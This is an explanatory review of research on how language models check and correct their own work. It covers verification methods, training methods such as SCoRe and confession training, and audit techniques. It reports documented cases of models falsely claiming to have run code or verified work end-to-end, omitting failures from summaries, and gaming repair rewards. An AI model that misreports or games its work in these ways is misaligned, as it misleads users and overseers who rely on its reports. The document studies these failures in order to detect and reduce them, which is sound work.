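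Even when a check starts without the earlier text, the same model still does it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open-weight models on nine tasks and had models judge answers in a separate prompt. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the calculation above, recomputation has a gain of 3 points and the different method nearly 19.

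Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from a different model family. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the judging model accepted. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. These results go further than the earlier finding that models correct an error more readily when it appears to be someone else's, because here the wrong answers really did come from different models.

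Lu and colleagues suggest that another reason strong reasoning models gain so little from judging themselves is that they have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The suggestion is reasonable, but the phrases don't show what the models checked, and the gain would also be small if the models made the same errors when judging as when solving.

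### Working backwards and changing the question

Backward verification is meant to make a model do different work without using a second model. The software hides a number in the question, supplies the proposed answer and asks the model to recover the number. Dhuliawala and colleagues mention work from 2022 that did this for mathematics problems. If the software hides the number of eggs, working back from $82 gives 48, which conflicts with the 16 in the question. But if it hides the price and the model reuses its figure of 41 eggs, then 82 ÷ 41 gives $2, which matches the question, and the wrong answer passes. The method also does little to catch misreadings, because the model may misread the question the same way in both directions.

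Hegde tried changing the question. Software turned the model's equations into a small program, replaced one number, and calculated what the same reasoning would now give. It then put the changed question to the model. When the price of an egg rose from $2 to $5, the program gave $205 and the model answered $450, so the original solution failed the test. (The right answer was $45.)

The method produced a usable test for 847 of the 1,319 test questions. Right solutions passed 54.5% of the time and wrong ones 16.4%, so passing raised the chance that a solution was right from 31.6% to 60.6%. The test also caught 81.4% of the wrong plans and misreadings, most of which a search for faults within the solution had missed. Failing meant much less, since nearly half of the right solutions also failed, mainly because the model often got the changed questions wrong. A stronger model should reject fewer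 of its right solutions. But a model whose mistakes are more consistent would let more wrong solutions through, since a solution passes if the model repeats the same mistake on the changed question.

Better detection barely improved the final answers. When Hegde used the test to help choose between the model's first answer and a second attempt, the number of right answers rose from 367 to 382, an increase that was not statistically significant. Among the answers Hegde's detector had flagged, second attempts corrected only 12.3% of the wrong ones and made 74.6% of the right ones wrong.

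### How often models try another method

No study seems to have measured how often the checks in ordinary reasoning traces use a new method, or how many more errors such checks catch than repeated calculations do. Long and colleagues list recomputation, constraint checks, test cases and checks that a solution is optimal, but they count them all as rechecks. Their results therefore don't show whether some kinds caught more errors than others.

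*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that long passages of reconsideration in DeepSeek-R1's traces typically tried a new approach, while short ones often went back over something the model had already reconsidered. The long passages were more common early in a trace. This suggests that late checks more often repeat earlier work, although a new approach to a problem is not always a check of an existing answer.

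*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) comes closest to counting how often models repeat a calculation and how often they check it another way. The study gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 mathematics problems and tools, and secretly replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. Without a checking step, the models answered 43 of 56 problems correctly. When the software prompted them to check every answer before finishing, they answered all 55 correctly. In those 55 trials, after the false result, they made a different tool call in 39, repeated the same call in 11, and made no further call in 5.

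Different calls were thus much more common than repeats, but a different call may still use the same method. The experiment also can't show which worked better, because the models always ended with the right answer. Repeating a call was unusually effective here because the fault affected only one call, so the tool gave the true result the next time. A model that recalculates its own wrong product may get it wrong again.

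There is some direct evidence that the type of check affects the verdict. *SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that reason about images, compared solving a problem again with looking for a contradiction. Solving it again gave more accurate verdicts overall but leaned strongly toward confirming the answer, while looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. When most answers are right, a check can be accurate by confirming nearly all of them, so looking for a contradiction may be more useful despite its lower accuracy.

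### Whether checking is easier than solving

Some problems, like the logical formulas described earlier, are much easier to check than to solve. Another example is coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. Checking a coloring only requires comparing the colors at the two ends of each link. Even so, a model may not be good at catching its own mistakes on such problems.

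Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4, a non-reasoning model. GPT-4 proposed a solution to a problem, judged it in a separate prompt, and tried again until it accepted a solution or ran out of attempts. For comparison, a reliable program replaced GPT-4 as the judge and reported only whether each solution was right. Each task had 100 problems. One task, Blocksworld, involves planning moves that stack blocks in a given order, and another, Mystery Blocksworld, is the same task with the names disguised.

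| Task | First answer right (%) | After self-critique (%) | With the program as judge (%) | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted (%) | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. Solutions in graph coloring and the Game of 24 are easy to check, but GPT-4 did not always carry out the checks properly. In graph coloring, it rejected 113 of 118 valid solutions, often because it reported edges that were not in the graph, and then replaced good answers with bad ones. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

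Newer models can do better. Stav and colleagues, for example, found large gains on logical formulas. The type of task still matters, as Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, logical formulas and mathematics than on questions of common sense or specialist knowledge. A model can check a finished Sudoku grid against the rules, whereas checking a recalled fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. But even on the easily checked tasks, the models that Lu and colleagues tested gained little from judging their own answers. Those were all open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the stronger models that Stav and colleagues included.

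A model that is good at solving problems isn't necessarily good at checking solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to produce solutions improved very little at judging them, and in some cases got worse.

### Deliberate checks in a mathematics project

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, August 2026) is an example of more independent checking. Claude supplied the mathematical ideas, proofs and code for the solutions. Padhi chose the problems, ran the computations and insisted on the checks, so this was not intrinsic self-correction.

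One rule was to try any new tool on a solved problem before using it on an open one. This revealed a software library that failed on its own documented examples, and a sign error that had corrupted two days of output. Elsewhere, Claude had built a chain of five steps and checked each against the one before. These checks could not rule out a mistake at the start of the chain, so a 20-line script compared the final result with seven independent values, and all seven matched.

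Padhi also used negative controls, which are calculations that ought to fail. One formula had two parts, and the full version matched the known results. This match didn't show that both parts were needed, so the project ran a version with one part missing. That version gave wrong results in exactly the cases where the missing part should have mattered.

Another problem concerned Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular chocolate bar, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The challenge was to find a bar with at least three winning first moves. The project found one of 10 by 42 squares, then derived the result again from a different set of game positions and confirmed it with a separately written program.

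Testing more cases was not always enough. One pattern held for five values in a row and failed at the sixth. Claude had reported such patterns as confidently as identities it had verified exactly. The second Chomp program was not a fully independent check, because Claude wrote all the project's code and could have made the same mistake in both programs. Comparisons with results that other people had established were a stronger test.

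## Checks that are announced but not carried out

A model that rechecks its work may repeat the original mistake, but it has still done a check. Models also write that they have tested a result when they haven't. A reader often can't tell, because the sentence looks the same either way.

### Four cases

Suppose a model has found that 17 × 24 = 408 and then writes about checking it.

| Case | Example | Is the statement false? | Who might be misled? |
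|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out in the text | "Check: 408 ÷ 24 = 17." | No | Nobody, since a reader can repeat the division |
| Possibly done in the activations | "I verified this and it holds", with no working shown | Unknown | A reader who imagines a more thorough check |
| Begun but not finished | "Let me divide 408 by 24. So the answer is 408." | No, because it states a plan and reports no result | A reader who takes the plan for a result |
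| Only asserted | "I verified this and it holds", when the model did nothing | Yes | Anyone who relies on it |

A check written out in full counts as carried out, though it may be useless if the model had already settled on its answer or doesn't use the result.

"I verified this and it holds" appears twice in the table because a reader can't tell from the words alone which case it is. The kind of check the model claims to have done can help distinguish them. A model could plausibly recompute 17 × 24 in its activations while writing a few words, but it can't run a program or open a file that way. Claims about operations outside the model are therefore the easiest to disprove, and false claims of this kind make up most of the documented cases.

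Unfinished checks are harder to count, but one study measured a related failure, in which models state what needs fixing and then don't fix it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test without copying known ones. Other language models flagged the failures. Each original model then explained its failures, wrote itself advice, and tried again with the advice in its prompt. Of the second attempts that failed, 84% failed in the same way as before, compared with 89% when the models had no advice. Many repeats would occur by chance if one kind of failure was very common, but the small difference suggests that the models made little use of their own advice.

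### Documented cases

In April 2025 Transluce, an AI research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code that it could not run. Because the model lacked this ability, we can tell that the claim was false without examining its activations. The claim was not necessarily a deliberate lie. A person given the same task could often truthfully say they had run the code, and a model that has learned from people's accounts of their work can write a similar account without doing the work.

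Newer models still do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes a test of 500 prompts that ask the model to do something, such as run code or read a file, without giving it the necessary tool. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic built the test from prompts that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had failed, so Mythos 5's 13% failure rate probably overstates how often it invents results in ordinary use.

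The same document reports that Anthropic used Claude to search 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 for clear mistakes. In 16 of those uses, the model had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, it edited a workflow that produces a revenue report, ran several checks without starting the workflow, and then told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The workflow failed immediately when the user ran it.

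In another case, the model was helping look for bugs in a system that stores login credentials. It reported that credentials with the same name could get mixed up, so one customer's requests might use another customer's credentials. It had opened a test session to investigate this but had done nothing in it. When the user asked for proof, the model checked the session, found no recorded events, and admitted that "we never looked". Anthropic put this case in a separate group of three uses in which the model had invented details.

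The model based its false claim about the workflow on real checks, but described them too broadly. A claim can also be out of date. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's document, mentions a code change that the model called "verified by tonight's run", although it had changed the code again after that run.

These 16 uses don't show how often "verified" is false. Anthropic's 1.8% is a share of all 886 uses, including any in which the model didn't claim a check. If the model claimed a check in only 200 of them, the 16 false claims would be 8% of its claims, not 1.8%. The search may also have missed false claims that no user tested.

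*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer by QwQ-32B from an earlier benchmark, where the task was to find how quickly a numerical method's error shrinks as its grid gets finer. QwQ wrote that it had verified its conclusion numerically with a quadratic test function, but reported no computation. It might have done some of the work out of sight, so the missing numbers don't prove the claim false. Even if QwQ ran the test, the result couldn't have shown how quickly the error shrinks, because symmetric methods of second, fourth and sixth order all handle a quadratic without error.

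In their benchmark of 436 atmospheric science problems, Ran and colleagues found ten responses in which a model had completely invented the execution of a calculation. Two automated annotators screened the suspicious responses, and two experts in the field confirmed them. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a pair of older specialised models, two from Qwen3.6-27B, and none from a frontier model. But the search relied on particular wording and covered only the responses, not the reasoning traces, so it could have missed inventions that were phrased differently or appeared only in a trace.

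False reports of checking can also affect research on language models. Lee (2026) discloses in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* that AI tools used in the study fabricated a summary of a code review, which a person caught before publication.

A related failure is leaving out a problem without falsely claiming to have checked anything. For example, if a model doesn't mention that a file it needed was missing, a user may wrongly conclude that all went well.

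### Comparing claims with the record

The most direct test is to match each claimed check to something the model did. The tester lists the claims, writes down the operation that would make each one true, and looks for it in the trace or tool log. If the operation is there, the tester also needs to know what it covered, whether it came after the last change to the work, and what result it gave. For example, "verified end-to-end" requires a run of the whole workflow, and "verified by tonight's run" requires that nobody changed the code afterwards.

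A tester can start the list with the instruction Long and colleagues gave their labelling model, which was to pick out sentences that carry out or begin a check of something already stated. That rule covers "Let me double-check the arithmetic here" whether or not any arithmetic follows, so the tester still has to match each announcement to an operation.

*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do machine-learning research, has an auditor trace every result an agent reports to a particular file and line in the logs. Warning signs include a result with no log behind it, a summary file that the agent wrote by hand, and a number that appears in the transcript before the evaluation that should have produced it. The auditor also looks for crashes, since a crashed run can't have produced a valid result.

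Checking a model's claims against the log works well for tool use, which leaves a record. If the log contains no test run, "I ran the tests" is false. But a trace with no written arithmetic doesn't disprove "I checked the sum", because the model may have done the arithmetic in its activations.

Even a complete log can be misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compares tool messages that leave out important information with clearer versions of the same messages. In one example, a user asked how many documents in an archive were from 1920. The search tool reported finding 20, and the agent answered that these were all of them. A second model, asked to compare the answer with the tool's output, wrongly accepted it. With the clearer messages, agents overclaimed much less in all but one category of test, and the checking models reversed most of their verdicts. Comparing the agent's answer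 with the log confirms that it ran the search it described, but can't show that the search covered the whole archive.

Some researchers try to detect invented tool results from the model's activations. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports accuracy in the mid-eighties for one such method and cautions that this is no guarantee. Suppose 2% of tool results are invented, and a detector is right 85% of the time on both invented and genuine results. Out of 1,000 results, it would flag 17 invented ones and 147 genuine ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. Flags could help researchers choose which logs to inspect, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that the model invented a result.

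### Planting an error

Another test is to plant an error that the claimed check would expose. If a model writes that it has added up a column of figures again but leaves the planted wrong total in place, it may have skipped the addition, or done it and drawn the wrong conclusion, as GPT-4 sometimes did in the Game of 24.

Let c be the probability that the model carries out the check, d the probability that the check exposes the error when the model does carry it out, and u the probability that the model notices the error without the check. The planted error then comes to light with probability

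c × d + (1 − c) × u

If u is zero, a model that always checks but catches only 40% of errors gets the same score as one that checks 40% of the time and catches every error when it does. A tool log can distinguish them because it shows c directly, and the tester can then measure d using only the cases where the check took place.

Tests that use planted errors can also miss skipped checks, because an unchecked answer may be right by luck. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) addresses this problem with tasks in which the model sees a table of five candidates and must decide whether the evidence establishes exactly one as the answer. One relevant entry is missing, and a single tool call would reveal it. Under the instructions, a missing entry means the value is unknown. The correct answer depends on that value, so any definite answer given without the call is unsupported, even if it is right.

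Qwen3-32B answered without making the tool call in 33 of 512 responses, while Gemma 4 31B made the call in all 512. In a separate set of 64 cases, Qwen3-32B skipped the call 21 times, and 11 of those answers were right by accident. Checking only for wrong answers would have missed these 11, more than half of the skipped checks. The tasks are artificial, and they measure skipped checks whether or not the model claimed to have done them, but the same design would work for false claims.

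Reporting can also be tested without requiring the model to check anything. Anthropic gave models transcripts of coding work with visible failures, such as tests that had not passed, and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 did much better, though slightly worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made it tempting to omit the problems by choosing transcripts in which the original model had misled its user.

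A model can also find a flaw without reporting it clearly. In another of Anthropic's tests, a script treated two missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 fixed the script and told the user. Mythos 5 noticed the same problem and mentioned that it skewed the results, but kept the zeros and described them as the script's "convention".

### Whether a trace asserts anything

One objection is that a reasoning trace can't contain false claims of checking because it doesn't claim anything. On this view, a trace is working text, like notes on scrap paper, and it can't deceive anyone because it isn't addressed to anyone. The model may write "I verified this" only because similar words have led to good answers in the past.

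The opposing view is that people and other systems rely on traces. Users read them to decide whether to trust an answer, and monitoring software searches them for misbehavior. The final answer also depends on the trace and may repeat its claims.

Boppana and colleagues analyse this using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice argued in 1975 that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what they have evidence for, stay relevant, and speak clearly. Listeners count on this and read more into a remark than its literal meaning. Someone who hears "I double-checked" will assume the check could have found a mistake.

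Boppana and colleagues argue that relevance and accuracy usually help a model earn rewards for right answers, while brevity and clarity don't. This would explain why traces tend to stay on topic and avoid obvious falsehoods, yet run long. If they are right, a monitor that treats the trace as cooperative speech will misinterpret it.

The argument explains padding better than it explains false claims of checking. A false statement in a trace tends to reduce the model's reward only if later steps depend on it. A multiplication error early in a calculation will often make the answer wrong, but "I verified this" usually comes after the result, which may be right whether or not the check took place. Rewarding right answers therefore does little to make that claim true. Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that their account explains less about cases where a model justifies its answer with reasons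 that didn't produce it, and false claims of checking resemble those cases.

A trace can reasonably be called working text, but the final answer is addressed to the user, so that doesn't excuse its false claim of "Verified end-to-end." Within a trace, such a claim matters if something later relies on it. The same model could do so, since the word "verified" stays in its context and may discourage another check.

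The reader could also be a different model. In one of Anthropic's cases, Mythos 5 was investigating a faulty software release and had given part of the work to a subagent, a separate instance of Claude. The subagent linked an alert to the release, and Mythos 5 passed this on to the user without comparing the times. The alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change took effect. The subagent's text misled Mythos 5, whether or not it was an assertion in the philosophical sense.

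### Training models to report their own shortcuts

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) propose a method aimed at getting honest reports from models without changing the trace. They suggest that badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning may accidentally teach models to misreport what they did. For example, if a grader can't see the tool log and prefers answers that mention testing, a model can earn more reward by mentioning tests it never ran.

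The confession method asks the model for a second output, called a confession, after it has given its answer. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and its reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If admitting a skipped test lowered the reward for the answer, the model would have a reason to hide that it skipped the test. Willison (2026) quotes members of the team behind the method comparing it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and still keep what it gained by misbehaving. According to ML Safety Newsletter's summary of the work, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used the confession step 25% of the time during training.

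The team trained GPT-5-Thinking this way and tested it on situations unlike those in training. When the model lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often admitted this in its confession. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, which suggests that much of the benefit came from asking for a separate report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method as an early proof of concept. The tests covered hallucination, instruction following, scheming and reward hacking, which means getting a reward without doing the intended task. False claims of checking could fall under several of these, but the team's abstract doesn't list them separately.

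A model can confess only what it can recognise. The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the main results in a limited form with models of around 8 billion parameters, and found, as the original team had, that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to verify its own work. (The confessions stayed honest when instructions pressed the model to be dishonest, except under an explicit jailbreak.)

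This limit should matter less for skipped checks than for wrong answers. A model has to find the error to report that a proof is wrong, but it only has to look back at its session to see that it never ran a test. Mythos 5 did this when it checked its session and found it empty. A check supposedly done in the activations leaves no record for the model to review, so its report that it skipped the check might be another guess.

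An eloquent admission of error is also poor evidence that a model understands its weaknesses. Lee asked six models to match three short texts to the ages and genders of their writers, then revealed the answers and asked for explanations. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using words such as "stereotyping" in 68 of 114 explanations. When given only the texts, it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

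### What "double-checked" tells a user

The phrase "double-checked" is evidence that an answer is right only if it appears in a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and writes the phrase in 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. An answer with the phrase is then right about 81% of the time, barely more than the 80% for all answers. In the earlier example, passing the check by a different method raised the figure from 80% to nearly 99%.

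A user can ask which check the model did, which version of the work it covered, and what the result was. For a calculation, the model can show a test that the user can follow, such as 408 ÷ 24 = 17. For work with tools, the tool log is better evidence than output quoted in the answer, because a model can also invent quoted output. If there is no log, the user can sometimes run the test directly, as the user with the revenue report did.

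Asking "Are you sure?" is less useful because it gives the model no new information. Bronder found a similar pattern when software continued the 33 conversations in which Qwen3-32B had answered without the missing entry. The model always withdrew its answer when a response supplied a disqualifying value, but never when a response of the same length came without one.

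## How training produces checking, and whether it can improve it

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding only the final answer. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each answer with an answer key, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable and that of failed attempts less probable. The key is not used after training, so any correction the model then makes on its own is still intrinsic.

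### One reward for the whole trace

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called GRPO, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* sets out the formula. For a group of attempts at the same problem, each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model tries 17 × 24 eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage, so training reinforces a check that fixes an error and a check that changes nothing equally. In one right attempt, the model might have caught the false 17 × 4 = 58 and corrected it, while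 in the other it might have reached 408 at once and added, "Let me double-check. 340 + 68 = 408."

Over many attempts, training affects useful and empty checks differently. From a given point in a trace, a check that makes success more likely will appear more often in the continuations that succeed, so training raises its probability. An empty check appears about as often in the continuations that fail, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. Rewarding the final answer therefore tends to reinforce useful checks but does little to remove useless ones. If all eight attempts are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about its checks on that problem.

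### Reflection in models that have had no such training

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows occasionally. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for reflection in base models, which have been trained only to predict text. They sampled eight answers to each of 500 competition problems at ten temperature settings. Phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again" appeared in models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families, most often in Qwen2.5, but not in Llama-3.1-8B. Most open attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result had started from Qwen2.5 models, so the reflection they reported was partly present before reinforcement learning.

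*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports the same for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "wait" and "Aha" in some solutions. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate. *SRPO* (2025) describes a training run in which checking was rare at the start and much more common later. This is compatible with the base model already checking occasionally, since training can make a rare behavior more frequent.

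Much of the base models' reflection was poor. Liu and colleagues found cases in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B abandoned a right answer after reflecting on it, or repeated itself without reaching one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong responses, although a weak model gives many wrong responses with or without reflection.

Liu and colleagues also offer a simple explanation for the sudden growth in response length that people had taken for an aha moment. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. An unreadable answer earned 0, a readable wrong one 0.1 and a right one 1. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to finish and format its answers, so responses got shorter. After that, it could gain more only by being right, and it began to retry more often, which made responses longer again.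 Liu and colleagues conclude that training gradually makes superficial reflection effective, though they infer this from rising rewards and did not measure recovery from errors.

Kou and colleagues tested whether training improves error detection, using their planted arithmetic errors. OLMo-3-7B hardly wrote "wait" after pretraining and picked up the word from later training data that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then more than doubled its frequency. Before that stage, "wait" followed 47.1% of planted errors and 19.9% of clean passages. Afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%, so the model raised more false alarms but became considerably better at distinguishing errors from clean passages. This is the best evidence here that a reward for final answers can improve detection. However, detection declined slightly on the same test in a 32-billion-parameter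 OLMo model that had already learned from reasoning traces.

Reinforcement learning does not preserve every habit a model learned earlier. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", then applied reinforcement learning based on its final answers. After 400 steps, the word did not appear in three million tokens of output, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

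### Habits that make the training work

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked whether such starting habits matter. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with identical reinforcement learning. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had shown four behaviors much more than Llama had: verifying results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

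To test whether the behaviors caused the difference, they first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at 30 to 35%, so extra length alone didn't help. Examples that displayed the behaviors but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. When the examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

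This evidence is strong, but it covers only two small models and one game. Countdown suits verification unusually well, because proposals are as easy to check as in the Game of 24 and it is usually solved by trying combinations until one works. Gandhi and colleagues also measured only overall success, which doesn't separate better first proposals from better checking. A study of Korean mathematics, *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), is consistent with their result. Reinforcement learning produced no self-correction in models that could not already reason well in Korean.

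### SCoRe: training the second attempt

Fine-tuning on error corrections reduced the blind spot for planted errors, but training on traces rich in reflection mainly improved first answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed why imitating examples of revision falls short and introduced SCoRe, the first training method to produce a clear gain in intrinsic self-correction.

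They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer 500 MATH problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error. The recovery and harm rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Recovery rate (%) | Harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Imitating the model's own successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12 | 35 |
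| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6 | 54.0 | 6 | 4 |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11 | 7 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Imitation failed in two ways. Kumar and colleagues call the first distribution shift. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but fine-tuning changed which mistakes the model made, so as training went on, it got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. The second was behavior collapse, in which the model gives the best first answer it can and then doesn't change it. The fifth row is an extreme case, with no answer changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

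Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the first problem but not the second. A model that answers well and changes nothing earns as much on the training problems as one that has learned to revise. SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can then do better only by revising. In the second stage both attempts earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus:

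bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

With α at 10, for example, the second attempt's reward is 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −10 for changing a right one to wrong. Removing the first stage cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6.

In one printed example, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It multiplied out to 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it used a simpler method instead of repeating the division. It replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3.

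#### How large the gain was

The paper's headline figure is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. The original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, while SCoRe's rose by 4.4. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 come from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. But a sensible user would not have asked the original model for a revision that lowered its accuracy. The fairest comparison is with a version that Kumar and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, on single answers, which scored 61.8% on its first attempt. SCoRe scored 64.4% after two attempts, which is 2.6 points higher, or 13 problems out of 500.

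The extra attempt seems worth the compute. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 solutions and their revisions raised it by 10.5. Mirzaei found the opposite in models without this training.

The gain also carried over to a second set of programming tasks. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one collection of short Python problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. Revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6% in the trained model, and from 53.7% to 56.7% in the original. First answers had not improved, so the gain came from revision, with a higher recovery rate and a lower harm rate. They trained for only one round of revision and did not test whether skill at mathematics carried over to code.

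### After SCoRe

Several later methods dropped the fixed pair of attempts. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes two of them. SPOC trains a model to alternate between solving and verifying without being prompted to, and S²R rewards individual steps as well as outcomes.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), from Microsoft Research, is the most demanding recent test of SCoRe. Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe and compared it with their own method, Self-Disagreement. In Self-Disagreement, the model answers, argues against its answer in a separate context, decides whether the objection is correct, and answers again. It earns rewards for getting the first answer, the decision and the final answer right. It is penalized equally for abandoning a correct answer and for rejecting a correct objection.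 The table shows Gemma's average over nine benchmarks that were not in the training data.

| Training | First answer (%) | After its own objection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 19.9 |
| Final answers only | 37.0 | 23.1 |
| SCoRe | 32.9 | 31.5 |
| Self-Disagreement | 36.9 | 37.8 |

In the second row, training on final answers raised first-answer accuracy by ten points but left the model nearly unable to resist its own counterarguments. Self-Disagreement removed the resulting loss of accuracy, but the exchange still raised accuracy less than a point above that of the first answers.

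Models trained with SCoRe were no better than untrained models at defending right answers when the objections came from a stronger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Qwen3-8B kept 30.6% of its right answers before training, 26.9% after SCoRe and 78.0% after Self-Disagreement. Part of the gain from Self-Disagreement came from the model changing its answers less often in general, because the share of valid objections it accepted also fell, from 97.0% to 73.4%. But when Abbasloo and Cheng made the untrained model switch answers just as rarely, it was still worse at choosing when to switch, so Self-Disagreement did improve the model's judgement.

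Practice at answering objections seems to have improved Qwen3-8B's rulings on them more than the reward for correct rulings did. The model separated good objections from bad ones about as well when it had to give a ruling but was not rewarded for getting it right. Adding the reward mainly made it more likely to keep its answer.

Any reward for repairs could also teach a model to give a bad first answer and then fix it. Abbasloo and Cheng report that this happened in their experiments, so they track first answers separately. First answers improved in their final runs, as they had in SCoRe's mathematics results.

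### Training a model to judge its own solutions

Models trained on final answers often accept their own wrong solutions, as *FABSVer* (2026) notes. The direct remedy is to show the model a problem and one of its own solutions, ask whether the solution is correct, and reward a correct verdict.

*Learning to Self-Verify* trained non-reasoning Qwen2.5 models with this reward and none for solving problems. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not do well by accepting every solution. The last three columns show how often the models correctly judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

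| Size | Problems solved: trained to solve (%) | Problems solved: trained to judge (%) | Verdicts right: untrained (%) | Verdicts right: trained to solve (%) | Verdicts right: trained to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

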